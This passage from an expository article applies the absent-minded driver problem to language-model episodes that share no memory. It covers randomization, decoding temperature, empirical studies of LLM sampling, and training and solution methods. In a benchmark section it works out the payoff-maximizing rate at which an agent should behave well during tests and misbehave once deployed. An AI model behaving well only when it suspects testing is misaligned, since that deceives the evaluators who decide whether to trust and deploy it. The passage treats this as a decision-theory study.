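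One way to construct such payoffs is to take a path on which the decision maker acts twice at the same information set and chooses differently each time, then assign 1 to the end of that path and 0 to every other outcome. A deterministic policy repeats its action, so it never reaches that end, but a policy that gives both actions some probability sometimes does. On the driver's road, only the second exit then has a payoff of 1, so the expected payoff is p(1 − p), which is 1/4 for a coin toss and 0 for both deterministic plans. Randomizing doesn't always help, though. With payoffs of 2, 0 and 3, the driver still does best by always continuing.

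### One draw for the task or one in each episode

Game theorists distinguish two ways of randomizing. Under a *behavioural strategy*, the decision maker makes an independent random draw each time he has to act. All the random policies so far are behavioural strategies. Under a *mixed strategy*, he makes one draw before the task starts, and it fixes his action in every episode.

Suppose the driver tosses a weighted coin in the bar to decide whether he will continue at every intersection, which has probability p, or exit at every intersection. He reaches the motel with probability p and the disastrous area with probability 1 − p, so his expected payoff is p, which never exceeds 1. He can get home only by acting differently at the two exits, and he can't do that when one toss fixes his action at both. In general, the value of a mixed strategy is an average of the values of deterministic plans,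 so it can't exceed the value of the best plan.

Real systems can fall between these two cases. Let x be the probability that the draws are "continue" for the first intersection and "exit" for the second. If the probability of continuing is p at each intersection, both draws are "continue" with probability p − x, and the expected payoff is

4x + (p − x) = p + 3x.

With one shared draw, x is 0. With two independent draws, x is p(1 − p), and the formula becomes V(p) again. The table gives the formula's best p for these cases and some others.

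| Relation between the two draws | Best p | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1 | 1 |
| One shared draw half the time, independent draws otherwise | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| One shared draw a fifth of the time, independent draws otherwise | 0.71 | 1.20 |
| Independent | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Always opposite | 0.50 | 2 |

If the episodes share a draw at least two-thirds of the time, the driver should always continue instead of randomizing. Opposite draws are better than independent ones. They give a value of 2, which is what Gilboa's two agents get when one always exits and the other always continues.

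A shared draw can work better than independent draws when there is an opponent. With independent draws, the driver who flees from a policeman can't guarantee herself an escape probability above 0.38. If she tosses one fair coin before leaving and then either always continues or always exits, she escapes half the time wherever he waits. The game then has a Nash equilibrium, in which the policeman also tosses a fair coin. As Piccione and Rubinstein note, Isbell and the game theorist Harold Kuhn had shown that a game can lack an equilibrium in behavioural strategies because the two kinds of randomizing are not equivalent. A control program could give a model a shared draw by putting the same random number in every episode's input. The inputs would still be identical, so the model couldn't use them to tell which episode it was in.

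### Ten episodes and one report

Chance is more valuable when many episodes have to divide up a job. Suppose a monitoring service starts N episodes of one model with the same alert, and exactly one of them should file a report. If none does, nobody hears of the problem, and if several do, the duplicates set off conflicting repairs. The payoff is 1 for exactly one report and 0 otherwise. If each episode files with probability p, the expected payoff is

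V(p) = Np(1 − p)^(N−1).

If each of N episodes files with probability p, the chance that exactly one files is V = Np(1 − p)^(N−1). The slope of V is N(1 − p)^(N−2)(1 − Np), which is zero at p = 1/N, so each episode should file with probability 1/N. For ten episodes, the payoff is 0.9⁹, or about 0.387. No report arrives 35% of the time, and two or more arrive 26% of the time. As N grows, the payoff falls towards 1/e, about 0.368. Both deterministic policies are worth 0, and so is any policy in which all episodes act on the same random draw, because either every episode files or none does.

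At p = 1/10, the policy passes the one-episode test. Filing succeeds if none of the other nine episodes files, and not filing succeeds if exactly one of them does. Each has a 0.387 chance of success. But "always file" also passes, because the other nine reports make the task fail whatever this episode does.

The best policy is still random when duplicate reports do only minor harm. Suppose the first report adds 1 to the payoff and each extra one subtracts 0.1. With ten episodes, the best probability of filing for each is about 0.23, which gives an expected payoff of about 0.79, compared with 0.1 if every episode files.

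### A driver without a coin

If the driver can't randomize, neither of his two plans passes Aumann and colleagues' test. Continuing is the better plan when he chooses at the bar, but at an intersection he expects a payoff of 2 from exiting and 1 from continuing.

Piccione and Rubinstein's proof that the best plan always passes does not cover a driver without a coin, because it relies on small changes in the probability of exiting, which almost never affect both visits in the same drive. Compared with always continuing, exiting only at the first intersection loses 1 and exiting only at the second gains 3, for a total of 2. The driver divides this by his two visits and sees an advantage of 1 in exiting. But without a coin, a planner can only change both visits at once, so the driver exits at the first intersection, never reaches the second, and loses 1.

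Aumann and colleagues thought the case where the agent can't randomize was "not particularly interesting". Piccione and Rubinstein replied that rationality concerns choice from a given set of alternatives, which may or may not include random devices. They are right about the theory, since a decision tree without a coin flip is still a decision problem. Their reply also applies to software, because operators often set a model to produce its single most likely output. A designer can usually supply a random number, so the lack of one is mostly a design choice. But the model can't undo that choice during an episode, and it still has to act.

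The case also shows a difference between two ways of reasoning that agree when the driver can randomize. An evidential double halfer compares "continue everywhere", worth 1, with "exit everywhere", worth 0, and follows the plan to continue, while a causal thirder has no stable answer.

### Temperature, seeds and incidental differences

Whether a language model can choose randomly depends partly on a decoder setting called the *temperature*, T. The decoder raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1, this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. As T approaches 0, the decoder chooses the most likely token more and more often, and in the limit it always does, which is called *deterministic decoding*.

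Suppose the model expresses its choice as one token and gives "continue" a probability of 2/3 at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5, it continues with probability 0.80, and the driver's expected payoff falls from 1.33 to 1.28. At T = 0.2, the probability is 0.97 and the payoff is 1.06. At T = 0, the model always continues and gets 1. So whoever sets the temperature partly determines the policy. When a model reasons before it acts, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and no simple formula gives the resulting probability of continuing.

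Two episodes with the same input also share one draw if their decoders' random number generators start from the same value, or *seed*. A model with p = 2/3 then earns 0.67 on average, half of what it would earn with independent draws and less than it would earn by always continuing.

A model that gets its random numbers by writing and running code can have the same problem. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that when Google's Gemini models did this, their code usually set no seed. The sandbox then gave the same results in separate runs, probably because it fixed the seed itself. The draws improved when the prompt told the model to seed the generator, for example with the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed this instruction reliably, but Gemini 2.5 did not. Even with seeding, runs that started almost simultaneously could favour certain numbers.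 Copies running side by side, like those that control the main and spare servers, face this risk.

A deterministic model can still act differently in two episodes if their inputs differ. Suppose every input carries a request number that has no bearing on the task. If the model exits whenever the number is divisible by 3, then to a planner who doesn't know the numbers, it continues with probability 2/3. If the numbers are unrelated to each other, this works as well as independent random draws and gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

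If the control program numbers its requests consecutively from an unknown starting point, the rule does better, averaging 5/3 over three equally likely cases: the driver exits at once, continues twice, or continues and then exits. If he exits on even numbers, his two draws always differ and the average is 2. This holds as long as the first number is equally likely to be odd or even. If the model knew that the first episode always gets an odd number, the number would be evidence about the stage.

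Both rules require the model to use the number deliberately, which is less risky than relying on accidental effects of the input. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five games with hidden information. In 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, a near-equilibrium strategy varies its action with the situation. At temperature 0, the model took the same action in every situation in 10 of these. In a wider set of 46 combinations, raising the temperature to 0.2 cut such cases from 16 to 5. Models that ignore differences relevant to the game may well ignore irrelevant ones too.

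Other accidental differences do change what a model does, but nobody chose the resulting proportions. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random pick from "left, right, up, down, fire", the answers favoured "up", but after they reordered the list to "up, down, left, right, fire", the answers favoured "left" and "right".

### How accurately models produce a requested probability

A model that concludes that it should continue with probability 2/3 must also be able to continue with that probability. Researchers usually test this ability by asking a model for one random outcome in each of many separate calls and comparing the observed frequencies with the requested probabilities. Like the episodes, these calls share no memory.

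Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 calls for each at temperature 1. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. The eleventh passed only one, a choice between 0 and 1 in which 1 should have probability 0.7, close to the driver's 2/3. It answered 1 with a frequency within 0.02 of that target. Eight of the others were off by 0.27 to 0.32, about as much as a model that always answered 1.

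Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same behaviour in GPT-4o. When they asked it to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. It had understood the request but did not carry it out, since it gave 70% and 30% when asked in a single call to describe how the answers should be distributed.

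Models do not always fail this completely. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked four models to flip coins with 101 different biases, 100 times each. Averaged over four ways of wording the request, every model's frequencies were off by about 0.20. Wording made a large difference for Llama 3.1, whose average error was 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1 and 0.12, its lowest, when the prompt gave the probabilities of both outcomes. Longer reasoning before the answer did not reliably help. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models toss a nearly fair coin when prompted in one language but almost always give the same result in another.

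In the driver problem, continuing with probability p instead of the optimal 2/3 lowers the expected payoff by 3(p − 2/3)². At p = 0.9, the loss is 0.16 and the expected payoff is about 1.17. An error of 0.2 in either direction lowers the payoff by 0.12. Always continuing, the worst overshoot, lowers it by only 1/3, and any p between 1/3 and 1 does at least as well as the best deterministic plan. Errors matter much more in the example with ten episodes and one report. If each episode files with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the expected payoff falls from 0.39 to 0.12. If the model always gives the more likely answer, no episode files and the payoff is 0.

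An opponent who learns the model's habits can also exploit its errors. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the inspection frequencies attacks the server that the model inspects least. If the models inspected the servers equally often, this attacker would succeed 75% of the time. Given the models' actual choices over 1,024 calls, the attacker would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

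A model that always gives the likelier answer faces the same problem as the driver without a coin, even if it believes it randomizes. Suppose it calculates that continuing with probability 2/3 is best, assumes that its other episode follows this policy, and in fact always continues. It then gets 1 and, given its assumption, has no reason to change. If it learned how it actually behaves, it would face the same conflict as that driver.

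The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant is part of the cause. Jang and colleagues compared three assistants with the models they were built from, using five target distributions. They measured error as the share of probability on the wrong outcomes, which is 0 for a perfect match. The average error was 0.19 or 0.20 for the original models and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for the assistants. In the OLMo-2 family, whose makers published every stage, the error rose at each stage of this training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further training on code did not raise the error in a Qwen model.

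Raising the temperature can't correct an extreme preference. For some of GPT-4o's targets, Jang and colleagues found a gap of more than 14 between the raw scores of the top two answers, which means odds of over a million to one. Producing a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature of a Qwen3 model to 10, and its answers still failed the tests and were often malformed.

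All these studies put the desired probability in the prompt, so they measure how well a model follows an explicit request to randomize. They leave open whether training can give a model a particular probability of acting, such as 2/3, in a particular task. A trained model may act with roughly that probability without being able to state it.

### Better sources of chance

The most reliable remedy is to supply the randomness from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked the model to convert it into an outcome. Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters passed the statistical tests for both a choice among ten digits and a bell curve. With this method, the driver continues if the number is below 2/3. Each episode needs a fresh number, because episodes that reuse one share a draw. Gu and colleagues suggest giving agents a sampling tool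 that keeps its state between calls. But an episode that could read that state might be able to tell that another episode had already used the tool.

A model can randomize without outside help by combining many small random choices made by its own decoder. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) prompted models to write a random string and then calculate their choice from it. For example, a model might add up the codes of the characters, divide by 3, and exit if the remainder is 0. If each character is drawn independently and isn't too predictable, the three remainders become closer to equally likely as the string grows. Suppose 30% of the probability for each character's remainder would have to move to make the three remainders equally likely. By one of the paper's bounds, ten characters bring that share below 0.5% for the final remainder.

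In the experiments, GPT-4o's error on a choice between two unequal options was 0.117 in every run, on a scale where 0 is perfect. A model that always gives the likelier answer to a 70/30 request makes exactly this error. Writing the string first reduced GPT-4o's error to 0.010 and reduced the error of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 0.070 to 0.002. For a 70/30 target, the remaining errors put the probability off by roughly 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1, which would lower the driver's expected payoff by about 0.05 and 0.01. The method also works for reasoning models whose temperature users can't set. But the decoder has to randomize, because at temperature 0 or with a shared seed, the model writes the same string in identical episodes.

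A long random number may work as well as a string. The 2026 study of coin tosses in different languages also tested models on generating random four-digit PINs, and most models' PINs were nearly uniformly distributed. A model could generate a PIN and continue if it is below 6667, which would give it about a 2/3 chance of continuing.

In Xiao and colleagues' method, an ordinary program tosses a fair coin and the model only decides whether to accept the result. For the driver, the model would always accept "continue" and accept "exit" half the time, and the program would toss again after each rejection. Two-thirds of the accepted results would then be "continue". The model still has to make one random choice, but its mistakes matter less. If it accepted "exit" 70% of the time instead of 50%, the driver would continue with probability 0.59 and get 1.31 on average. With this method, Llama's average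 error fell from 0.20 to 0.06. The method needs an outside coin, though, and a program that has one could make the whole choice itself.

Training can change the model's probabilities directly. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that gave heads a probability of 0.678 when the prompt asked for 0.005. The best remedy they tried without training removed only 19% of the model's error over their test distributions, and larger models that had not been trained this way did no better. They then had the model answer each prompt many times and rewarded each answer that appeared less often among the other answers than it should have. A single score for the whole group would have given every answer the same reward, so the model would have had nothing to learn from.

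After one to three hours of training on a graphics chip, the probability of heads was 0.041. The error on types of distribution outside the training set fell but remained considerable. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) also trains models to match known distributions, and tests whether the skill carries over to random choices described in ordinary language. Such training teaches a model to choose with a probability that someone has already set, so a designer must still find the right probability for the task.

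## Finding the best policy by calculation and by training

A model can use a random number to continue with probability 2/3, but someone first has to work out that 2/3 is the best probability. For the driver, this takes a few lines of algebra. A deployed model receives many different inputs and may run any number of episodes in one task, so calculating its best policy can be too slow to be practical. Its policy comes from training, which changes the weights in small steps and can stop at an inferior policy.

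### Decision processes without memory

Computer scientists usually describe such tasks as *partially observable Markov decision processes*. At any moment the task is in one of several states. The model receives an input that depends on the state, but never sees the state itself. The state and the model's action together determine the probabilities of the next state. In most of this literature, an agent can use its earlier inputs to work out what the state probably is, but in a *memoryless* process its policy can depend only on the current input. The driver's road is a memoryless process in which the two intersections are different states that produce the same input.

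Unlike a decision tree, a process can return to the same state any number of times. Suppose an agent has to repair a service that needs a restart and then a rollback. Every episode has the same input, and the model either restarts or rolls back. The wrong action changes nothing, and each episode costs 1. If the model restarts with probability p, the restart takes 1/p episodes on average and the rollback then takes 1/(1 − p), so

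V(p) = −1/p − 1/(1 − p).

This is highest at p = 1/2, where the repair takes four episodes on average. A model that always takes the same action never finishes.

In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved that every planning-optimal policy for a memoryless process passes the causal thirder's test. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved this for trees. Taylor assumed that the expected number of episodes is finite, which holds in the repair task whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. As with trees, the slope of V is the gain a causal thirder sees in one episode, times the expected number of episodes with the same input.

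The repair task shows that this works with loops too. If p = 2/3, the service spends an average of 1.5 episodes waiting for the restart and 3 waiting for the rollback, so a thirder gives probability 1/3 to the first state. After a restart now, the repair needs 3 more episodes on average in either state. After a rollback now, it needs 4.5 more on average in the first state and none in the second, which averages to 1.5 over the two states. Restarting is therefore worse by 1.5 episodes. Multiplying this by the 4.5 expected episodes gives a slope of −6.75, the same as differentiating V.

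The converse fails here, as it does on trees, because inferior policies such as "always exit" on the road with payoffs 2, 0 and 3 can also pass. Taylor concluded that a planning-optimal agent can be seen as a causal thirder with some additional method for avoiding these inferior policies.

### Following the slope of V

*Gradient ascent* is the simplest method of improving a policy in small steps. It calculates the slope of V at the current p, adds a small multiple η of that slope to p, and repeats. The driver's slope is 4 − 6p, so each step multiplies the distance from 2/3 by 1 − 6η. With η = 0.1, a driver who starts at p = 0.1 moves to 0.44, then 0.58, then 0.63, and approaches 2/3.

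On the road with payoffs 2, 0 and 3, the slope is 6p − 2, and each step of gradient ascent multiplies the distance between p and 1/3 by 1 + 6η. With η = 0.05, a start at 0.3 reaches p = 0 in nine steps, and a start at 0.4 reaches p = 1 in nine steps. Gradient ascent ends at "always exit", worth 2, from any start below 1/3, and at "always continue", worth 3, from any start above it. If the motel were worth 3,000, the dividing line would be at 1/3,000, so training from a random start would almost never end at "always exit". But training rarely starts from a random policy, and if earlier training has taught a model to exit almost every time, p may start below 1/3,000 and training would still end at "always exit".

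A trainer usually has no formula for V and has to estimate the slope from sampled tasks. The *policy gradient* method does this by making the actions in each sampled task more likely, in proportion to the task's payoff. Each "continue" counts 1/p towards raising p, and each "exit" counts 1/(1 − p) towards lowering it. The driver's three outcomes then contribute as follows:

- Exiting at once pays 0, so it contributes nothing.
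- Getting home has probability p(1 − p) and pays 4. Its contribution is 4p(1 − p)[1/p − 1/(1 − p)] = 4(1 − 2p).
- Reaching the motel has probability p² and pays 1. Its contribution is p² × 2/p = 2p.

The total is 4 − 6p, the slope of V. At p = 2/3 it is zero, because on average the drives that end at home contribute −4/3 and the drives that end at the motel contribute +4/3. The method works because it credits every episode in a drive with the final payoff, including the episode that ended before the payoff was known.

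A language model calculates a score s for "continue" relative to "exit", which gives p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training changes this score, and the slope of V with respect to it is p(1 − p)(4 − 6p). The slope is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so the driver reaches 2/3 only if p starts strictly between them. Learning is slow near these ends. At p = 0.001 the slope is about 0.004, compared with 0.25 at p = 1/2, because a model that almost never continues produces almost no drives that could teach it that continuing is better.

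### Credit from the next situation's value

Many reinforcement learning methods credit each action with any immediate reward plus the current estimate of what the next situation is worth, without waiting for the final payoff. This *bootstrapping* saves a lot of data when the agent can see the state. But a memoryless agent can identify its next situation only by its next input, and the driver's next input looks the same as his current one.

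Let v be the learner's estimate of the value of being at an intersection. The driver visits the first intersection once per drive and the second p times on average. Exiting earns a credit of 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so its average credit is 4p/(1 + p). Continuing earns a credit of v at the first and 1 at the second, for an average of (v + p)/(1 + p). The estimate v settles at the average of the two credits, weighted by 1 − p and p, which gives v = 4p − 3p². This happens to equal V(p). Continuing then has an advantage over exiting of

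(V(p) + p − 4p)/(1 + p) = p(1 − 3p)/(1 + p).

The advantage is positive below p = 1/3 and negative above it, so the learner settles at p = 1/3. That policy has a value of 1, the same as always continuing.

The error arises because the learner undervalues continuing at the first intersection. At p = 2/3, a driver who continues there earns 2 on average, because he is then at the second intersection. The learner instead uses 4/3, its estimated value for any intersection. It therefore estimates that exiting is worth 1.6 and continuing 1.2, when both are worth 1.6.

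The same error helps on the road with payoffs 2, 0 and 3. The average credit is 2/(1 + p) for exiting and (V(p) + 3p)/(1 + p) for continuing. The credit for continuing is higher by (p + 3p²)/(1 + p), which is positive at every p above 0. The learner therefore reaches the best policy even from starting points where gradient ascent ends at "always exit", because it overrates the second intersection, which a driver has to pass to reach the motel.

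| Payoffs (first exit, second exit, motel) | Where credit from the final payoff leads | Where credit from the next input's estimated value leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 1 | p = 2/3, worth 1.33 | p = 1/3, worth 1 |
| 2, 0, 3 | p = 0, worth 2, from starts below 1/3; p = 1, worth 3, from starts above | p = 1, worth 3 |

In 2021, James Bell and colleagues proved a related result about learners that estimate each action's value and favour the actions with the highest estimates. They studied tasks in which the payoffs can depend on the policy itself, for example because someone predicts it. If such a learner settles on a policy, every action the policy uses must have the highest value given that policy. In some of these tasks no optimal policy meets this condition, so the learner can't settle on an optimal policy. In the driver's case, bootstrapped estimates meet the condition at p = 1/3 but not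 at p = 2/3, where exiting has the higher estimate.

Giving some weight to later results corrects most of the driver's error. If the credit for continuing at the first intersection is half the final payoff and half the estimate v, the balance moves to p ≈ 0.61, with an expected payoff of 1.32. Such methods use *eligibility traces*, which pass credit back to earlier actions. In the late 1990s, Loch's *The Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* compared traces of different lengths on four small problems from the literature. The one-step learner fell short of the best known memoryless policy on three of them, while the two-step learner, which also credits the preceding action, found it on all four. In a simulated office with 89 states, the one-step learner's policy reached the goal in 51% of trials, compared with 77% for the two-step learner's. Loch tried and failed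 to construct a problem that needed longer traces.

Recent evidence is less encouraging. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, trained agents on a grid of four squares. Before moving, an agent could check whether it was in the left or right half, or the top or bottom half, and its policy could depend only on the results since its last move. The best deterministic policy was to check once and then move. Q-learning, a standard bootstrapping method, found that policy in 3% of training runs, each of a million steps. When the policy could depend on the agent's position, Q-learning found the best policy in 50% of runs. The failed runs mostly ended in a trivial policy, such as always moving in the same direction.

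This contradicts the older results less than it seems to, because the 3% is an average over hundreds of combinations of settings, many of them presumably poor, whereas Loch reported one set that worked. Kohler and colleagues also accepted only deterministic policies, because they wanted readable decision trees, although a random policy would have been better for some question rewards. Still, they make a good case that the hidden position caused the failures, since the same methods succeeded consistently on a classification task where the agent's actions had no influence on which item came next.

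They also tested learners that used the true state to estimate values during training, while the policy still received only the input. Q-learning and a similar method found the best policy more often this way. In the driver's case, this removes the error completely. If the trainer estimates the second intersection's value separately, continuing at the first is credited with 4 − 3p, and the two actions balance at p = 2/3. A company that trains the database agent usually knows which stage each episode was in, even if the agent's input doesn't show it, so it can make this correction without changing that input.

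### How hard the best policy is to find

For one input with two actions, a plot of V shows the maximum. With many inputs, finding the maximum is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast general method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Tewolde and colleagues show this in their 2023 article with a logical puzzle that is easy to restate in terms of model episodes. The puzzle is to satisfy every condition in a long list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A control program picks one condition at random and asks about each of its three letters in a separate episode, without mentioning the condition. The payoff is 1 if the three answers satisfy the condition and 0 otherwise. A policy earns 1 on average only if its answers satisfy every condition at once, and finding such answers is a standard NP-hard problem.

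Finding an approximately best policy is also hard. If each condition mentions three different letters, a model that answers every question with a coin toss averages 7/8. But Tewolde and colleagues point out in 2024 that with payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell tasks in which some policy reaches a target from tasks in which every policy misses it by a fixed margin of just under 1/8. They also prove that the problem stays hard with a single input that comes up at most twice, if the model has many actions. It becomes manageable if the total number of actions, over all inputs, is small and fixed.

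A policy that merely passes one of the in-episode tests is easier to find. A small task from the 2023 article shows how the standards differ. The model chooses L, C or R at one input, with probabilities l, c and r, and X or Y at another, with probabilities x and y. The value of its policy is

5lrx + ry.

Always choosing C at the first input and X at the second is worth 0. This policy passes the causal test, because earning the 5 takes one L and one R, and changing a single choice can't produce both. It fails the evidential test, because choosing L and R with equal probability at the first input would raise the value to 5/4. Always choosing R at the first input and Y at the second is worth 1 and passes both tests, since no change at one input alone improves it. The best policy combines the even mixture of L and R with X and is worth 5/4. To reach it from the policy of R and Y, the model has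 to change its behaviour at both inputs together.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that the policies that pass the causal test are exactly the points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum of V, so gradient ascent searches for these policies. According to the 2024 article, an algorithm can find one to moderate precision in time that grows polynomially with the size of the task. If the error has to be exponentially small, the problem is among the hardest in a class called CLS, for which computer scientists expect no fast general method.

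An algorithm can find a policy that passes the evidential test by taking the inputs in turn and replacing the policy at each with the best one given the others. Every replacement raises V, so the process eventually stops. If each input has a small fixed number of actions, the process is also fast to moderate precision, but finding a policy with exponentially small error is complete for PLS, a class that probably contains harder problems than CLS. With many actions, even one replacement can be hard to calculate. Checking a proposed policy is also harder than for the causal test, because it requires comparing the policy with every random mixture of actions instead of making one comparison per action.

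Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. The advantage is limited to finding some policy that passes. The 2023 article proves that deciding whether a passing policy with at least a given value exists is again NP-hard. Under either test, a policy that passes can also be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

### Sixty-one test problems

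These results concern the worst case. To see how methods do on plausible tasks, Tewolde and colleagues built a set of 61 test problems in 2026, with decision trees of between 86 and about 23 million nodes. The problems are of three types:

- In *simulation* problems, a tester may run the agent several times in situations it can't tell from deployment, and deploys it only if it behaves well each time.
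- In *detection* problems, the agent searches a network of people for suitable candidates, such as blood donors. For privacy reasons it forgets whom it has already found unsuitable. One version resembles the game Battleship with a player who forgets every shot that missed.
- *Random* problems have randomly generated trees and payoffs.

The simplest simulation problem involves an agent that earns 10 for misbehaving once deployed and 1 for behaving well. The tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. Failing a test pays 0. If the agent behaves well with probability g, its expected payoff is

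(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The best policy is to behave well with probability 0.55, which is worth 2.43. Always misbehaving is worth 2 and also satisfies the causal test, because an agent that misbehaves in nearly every episode gains almost nothing by passing a single test. Gradient ascent ends at always misbehaving if g starts below about 0.02.

Tewolde and colleagues compared three approaches. Gurobi, a commercial program, searches for the planning-optimal policy and can prove when it has found it. Several versions of gradient ascent search for policies that pass the causal test. One of them, AMSGrad, is related to the optimizers that train neural networks. *Regret matching*, a game theory method used in several landmark poker programs, keeps a running total for each action of how much better that action would have done than the current policy. It then chooses actions in proportion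 to their positive totals. A variant, RM+, resets negative totals to zero.

This can work quickly. If the driver starts at p = 1/2, RM+ moves him to 1, then 0.2, 0.656, 0.664 and 0.666. The first two steps overshoot by a lot, but the regret totals after them are nearly in the right proportion.

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best value any method found |
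|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient ascent, best of 4 step sizes | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad, best of 27 settings | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching | 84% | 70% |
| RM+ | 90% | 70% |

For Gurobi, converging means proving that a policy is optimal. For the other methods, it means coming very close to passing the causal test within a time limit, usually four hours. The table's comparison favors AMSGrad, because Tewolde and colleagues chose its settings separately for each problem, while regret matching has no settings to choose. Gurobi finished only on small problems, with at most about 100,000 nodes for simulation problems and 20,000 for the other types. On a detection problem with about 1,000 nodes, Gurobi took 84 seconds, while the other methods reached the same value in less than half a second.

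On the problems discussed most, every method reached the optimum wherever Gurobi had proved the optimal value, but the full results are less uniform. On a random problem with about 12,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 1.00 after nearly two hours, while gradient ascent and regret matching stopped within seconds at 0.97 and 0.93. On the simulation problems, every method that converged reached the same value.

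The fast methods fail badly in some specially constructed cases. In one, a policy that takes an action with probability x has value (xᵏ − ε)²/ε, which falls from ε at x = 0 before rising again towards x = 1. With ε = 0.01 and k = 100, about 95% of random starts lead both gradient ascent and regret matching to x = 0, where the value is 0.01, although the value at x = 1 is 98. In another case, the value is 16x²(1 − x)², as when four copies of a model have to split evenly between two jobs. Gradient ascent finds the best policy, x = 1/2, if it starts close enough. Regret matching jumps to x = 0 or x = 1 in its first step and stays there, because when all four copies choose the same job, one copy gains nothing by switching.

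All of these methods except sampling need the complete decision tree, which nobody has for a large deployed model. Tewolde and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning for tasks too large to write out. With reinforcement learning, how the trainer assigns credit to each episode matters again.

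## What changes when an episode has a hint or a memory

Training can bring the blind driver to an expected payoff of 4/3, the highest any policy can reach when every episode gets the same input. In real use, inputs usually differ a little. For example, an episode may receive a date, a log, files from earlier work, or notes a program stored for it. The model can use any of these to judge which episode it is in, and even an unreliable hint can let it do better than the best random policy.

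### An unreliable sign at each intersection

Suppose each intersection has a sign that reads "first" or "second", and that each sign is right with probability r, independently of the other. The driver continues on "first" and exits on "second". He gets past the first intersection with probability r. At the second, he exits for 4 with probability r and otherwise drives on to the motel for 1. The plan is worth

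r[4r + (1 − r)] = r(1 + 3r).

At r = 0.5, the signs contain no information, so following them is like flipping a coin, and the driver averages 1.25. At r = 0.8 he averages 2.72, and at r = 1 he gets 4, as a driver with a working memory would. Following the signs beats the best blind policy once r passes about 0.52.

When the signs are only slightly better than chance, the driver shouldn't follow them strictly. At r = 0.55, his best policy is to always continue on "first" and to continue 19% of the time on "second". This policy is worth 1.48, compared with 1.46 for following the signs strictly. From about r = 0.61 upwards, he should follow them strictly. Any r above 0.5 raises the best value above 4/3.

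The plan's value also depends on how the signs' errors are correlated. With r = 0.8, the plan is worth 3.2 if the two signs are always right or wrong together, as can happen when a model misunderstands how a control program numbers its stages. It is worth 2.6 if the signs are never both wrong on the same trip.

Proposition 3, which guarantees that the best plan passes the one-episode test, still applies to this driver. Chance now picks a sign before each of his choices, and each situation he can face belongs to exactly one of two information sets, one for "first" and one for "second". Even if he is wrong about where he is, he knows which sign he sees, so the proof works separately for each sign.

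With r = 0.8, for example, a driver who sees "second" believes that he is at the second intersection with probability 0.76, slightly below 0.8 because he doesn't always reach it. Exiting is then worth 3.05 and continuing 1.57. When he sees "first", continuing is worth 3.00 and exiting 0.67, so he keeps to the plan in both cases.

### A driver who misses an inference

The proof fails if the driver's information doesn't divide the situations into separate classes. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who always recognises the first intersection, but who can't tell at the second which one he is at. If he reasoned fully, he would infer from his own doubt that he was at the second, but the example assumes that he doesn't.

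Board studied variants of the driver's problem with this kind of information, including a counterexample to Proposition 3 and a case in which an agent with more information does worse than one with less. Two small calculations, not Board's own, show how each result can happen.

With the usual payoffs, the best plan Piccione and Rubinstein's driver can make at the bar is to continue when he recognises the first intersection and exit when he is unsure. This plan is worth 4. Under it he visits each intersection once per drive, so when he is unsure, he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting is then worth 2. If he continues, he expects to get 4 if he is at the first intersection, because he will exit at the next one, and 1 if he is at the second. Continuing is therefore worth 2.5, so he abandons a plan that would have taken him home. The policy that passes the test is to continue with probability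 1/3 when unsure, and it is worth only 3.

If b is the probability the driver gives to being at the first intersection, exiting is worth 4(1 − b) and continuing is worth 1 + 3b, so he keeps to the plan as long as b is below 3/7. Piccione and Rubinstein cite a version that Rubinstein had discussed in 1991, in which the driver who reaches the second intersection thinks there is a 10% chance that he is at the first, and so exits as planned. But if he always recognises the first intersection, no ordinary decision tree yields that 10%, and Piccione and Rubinstein concluded that such cases need new analytical frameworks.

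An ordinary tree can produce the figure if he recognises the first intersection 90% of the time and never recognises the second. If he exits whenever he is unsure, 10% of his unsure moments come at the first intersection. The situations again fall into two separate classes, Proposition 3 applies, and the plan is worth 3.6.

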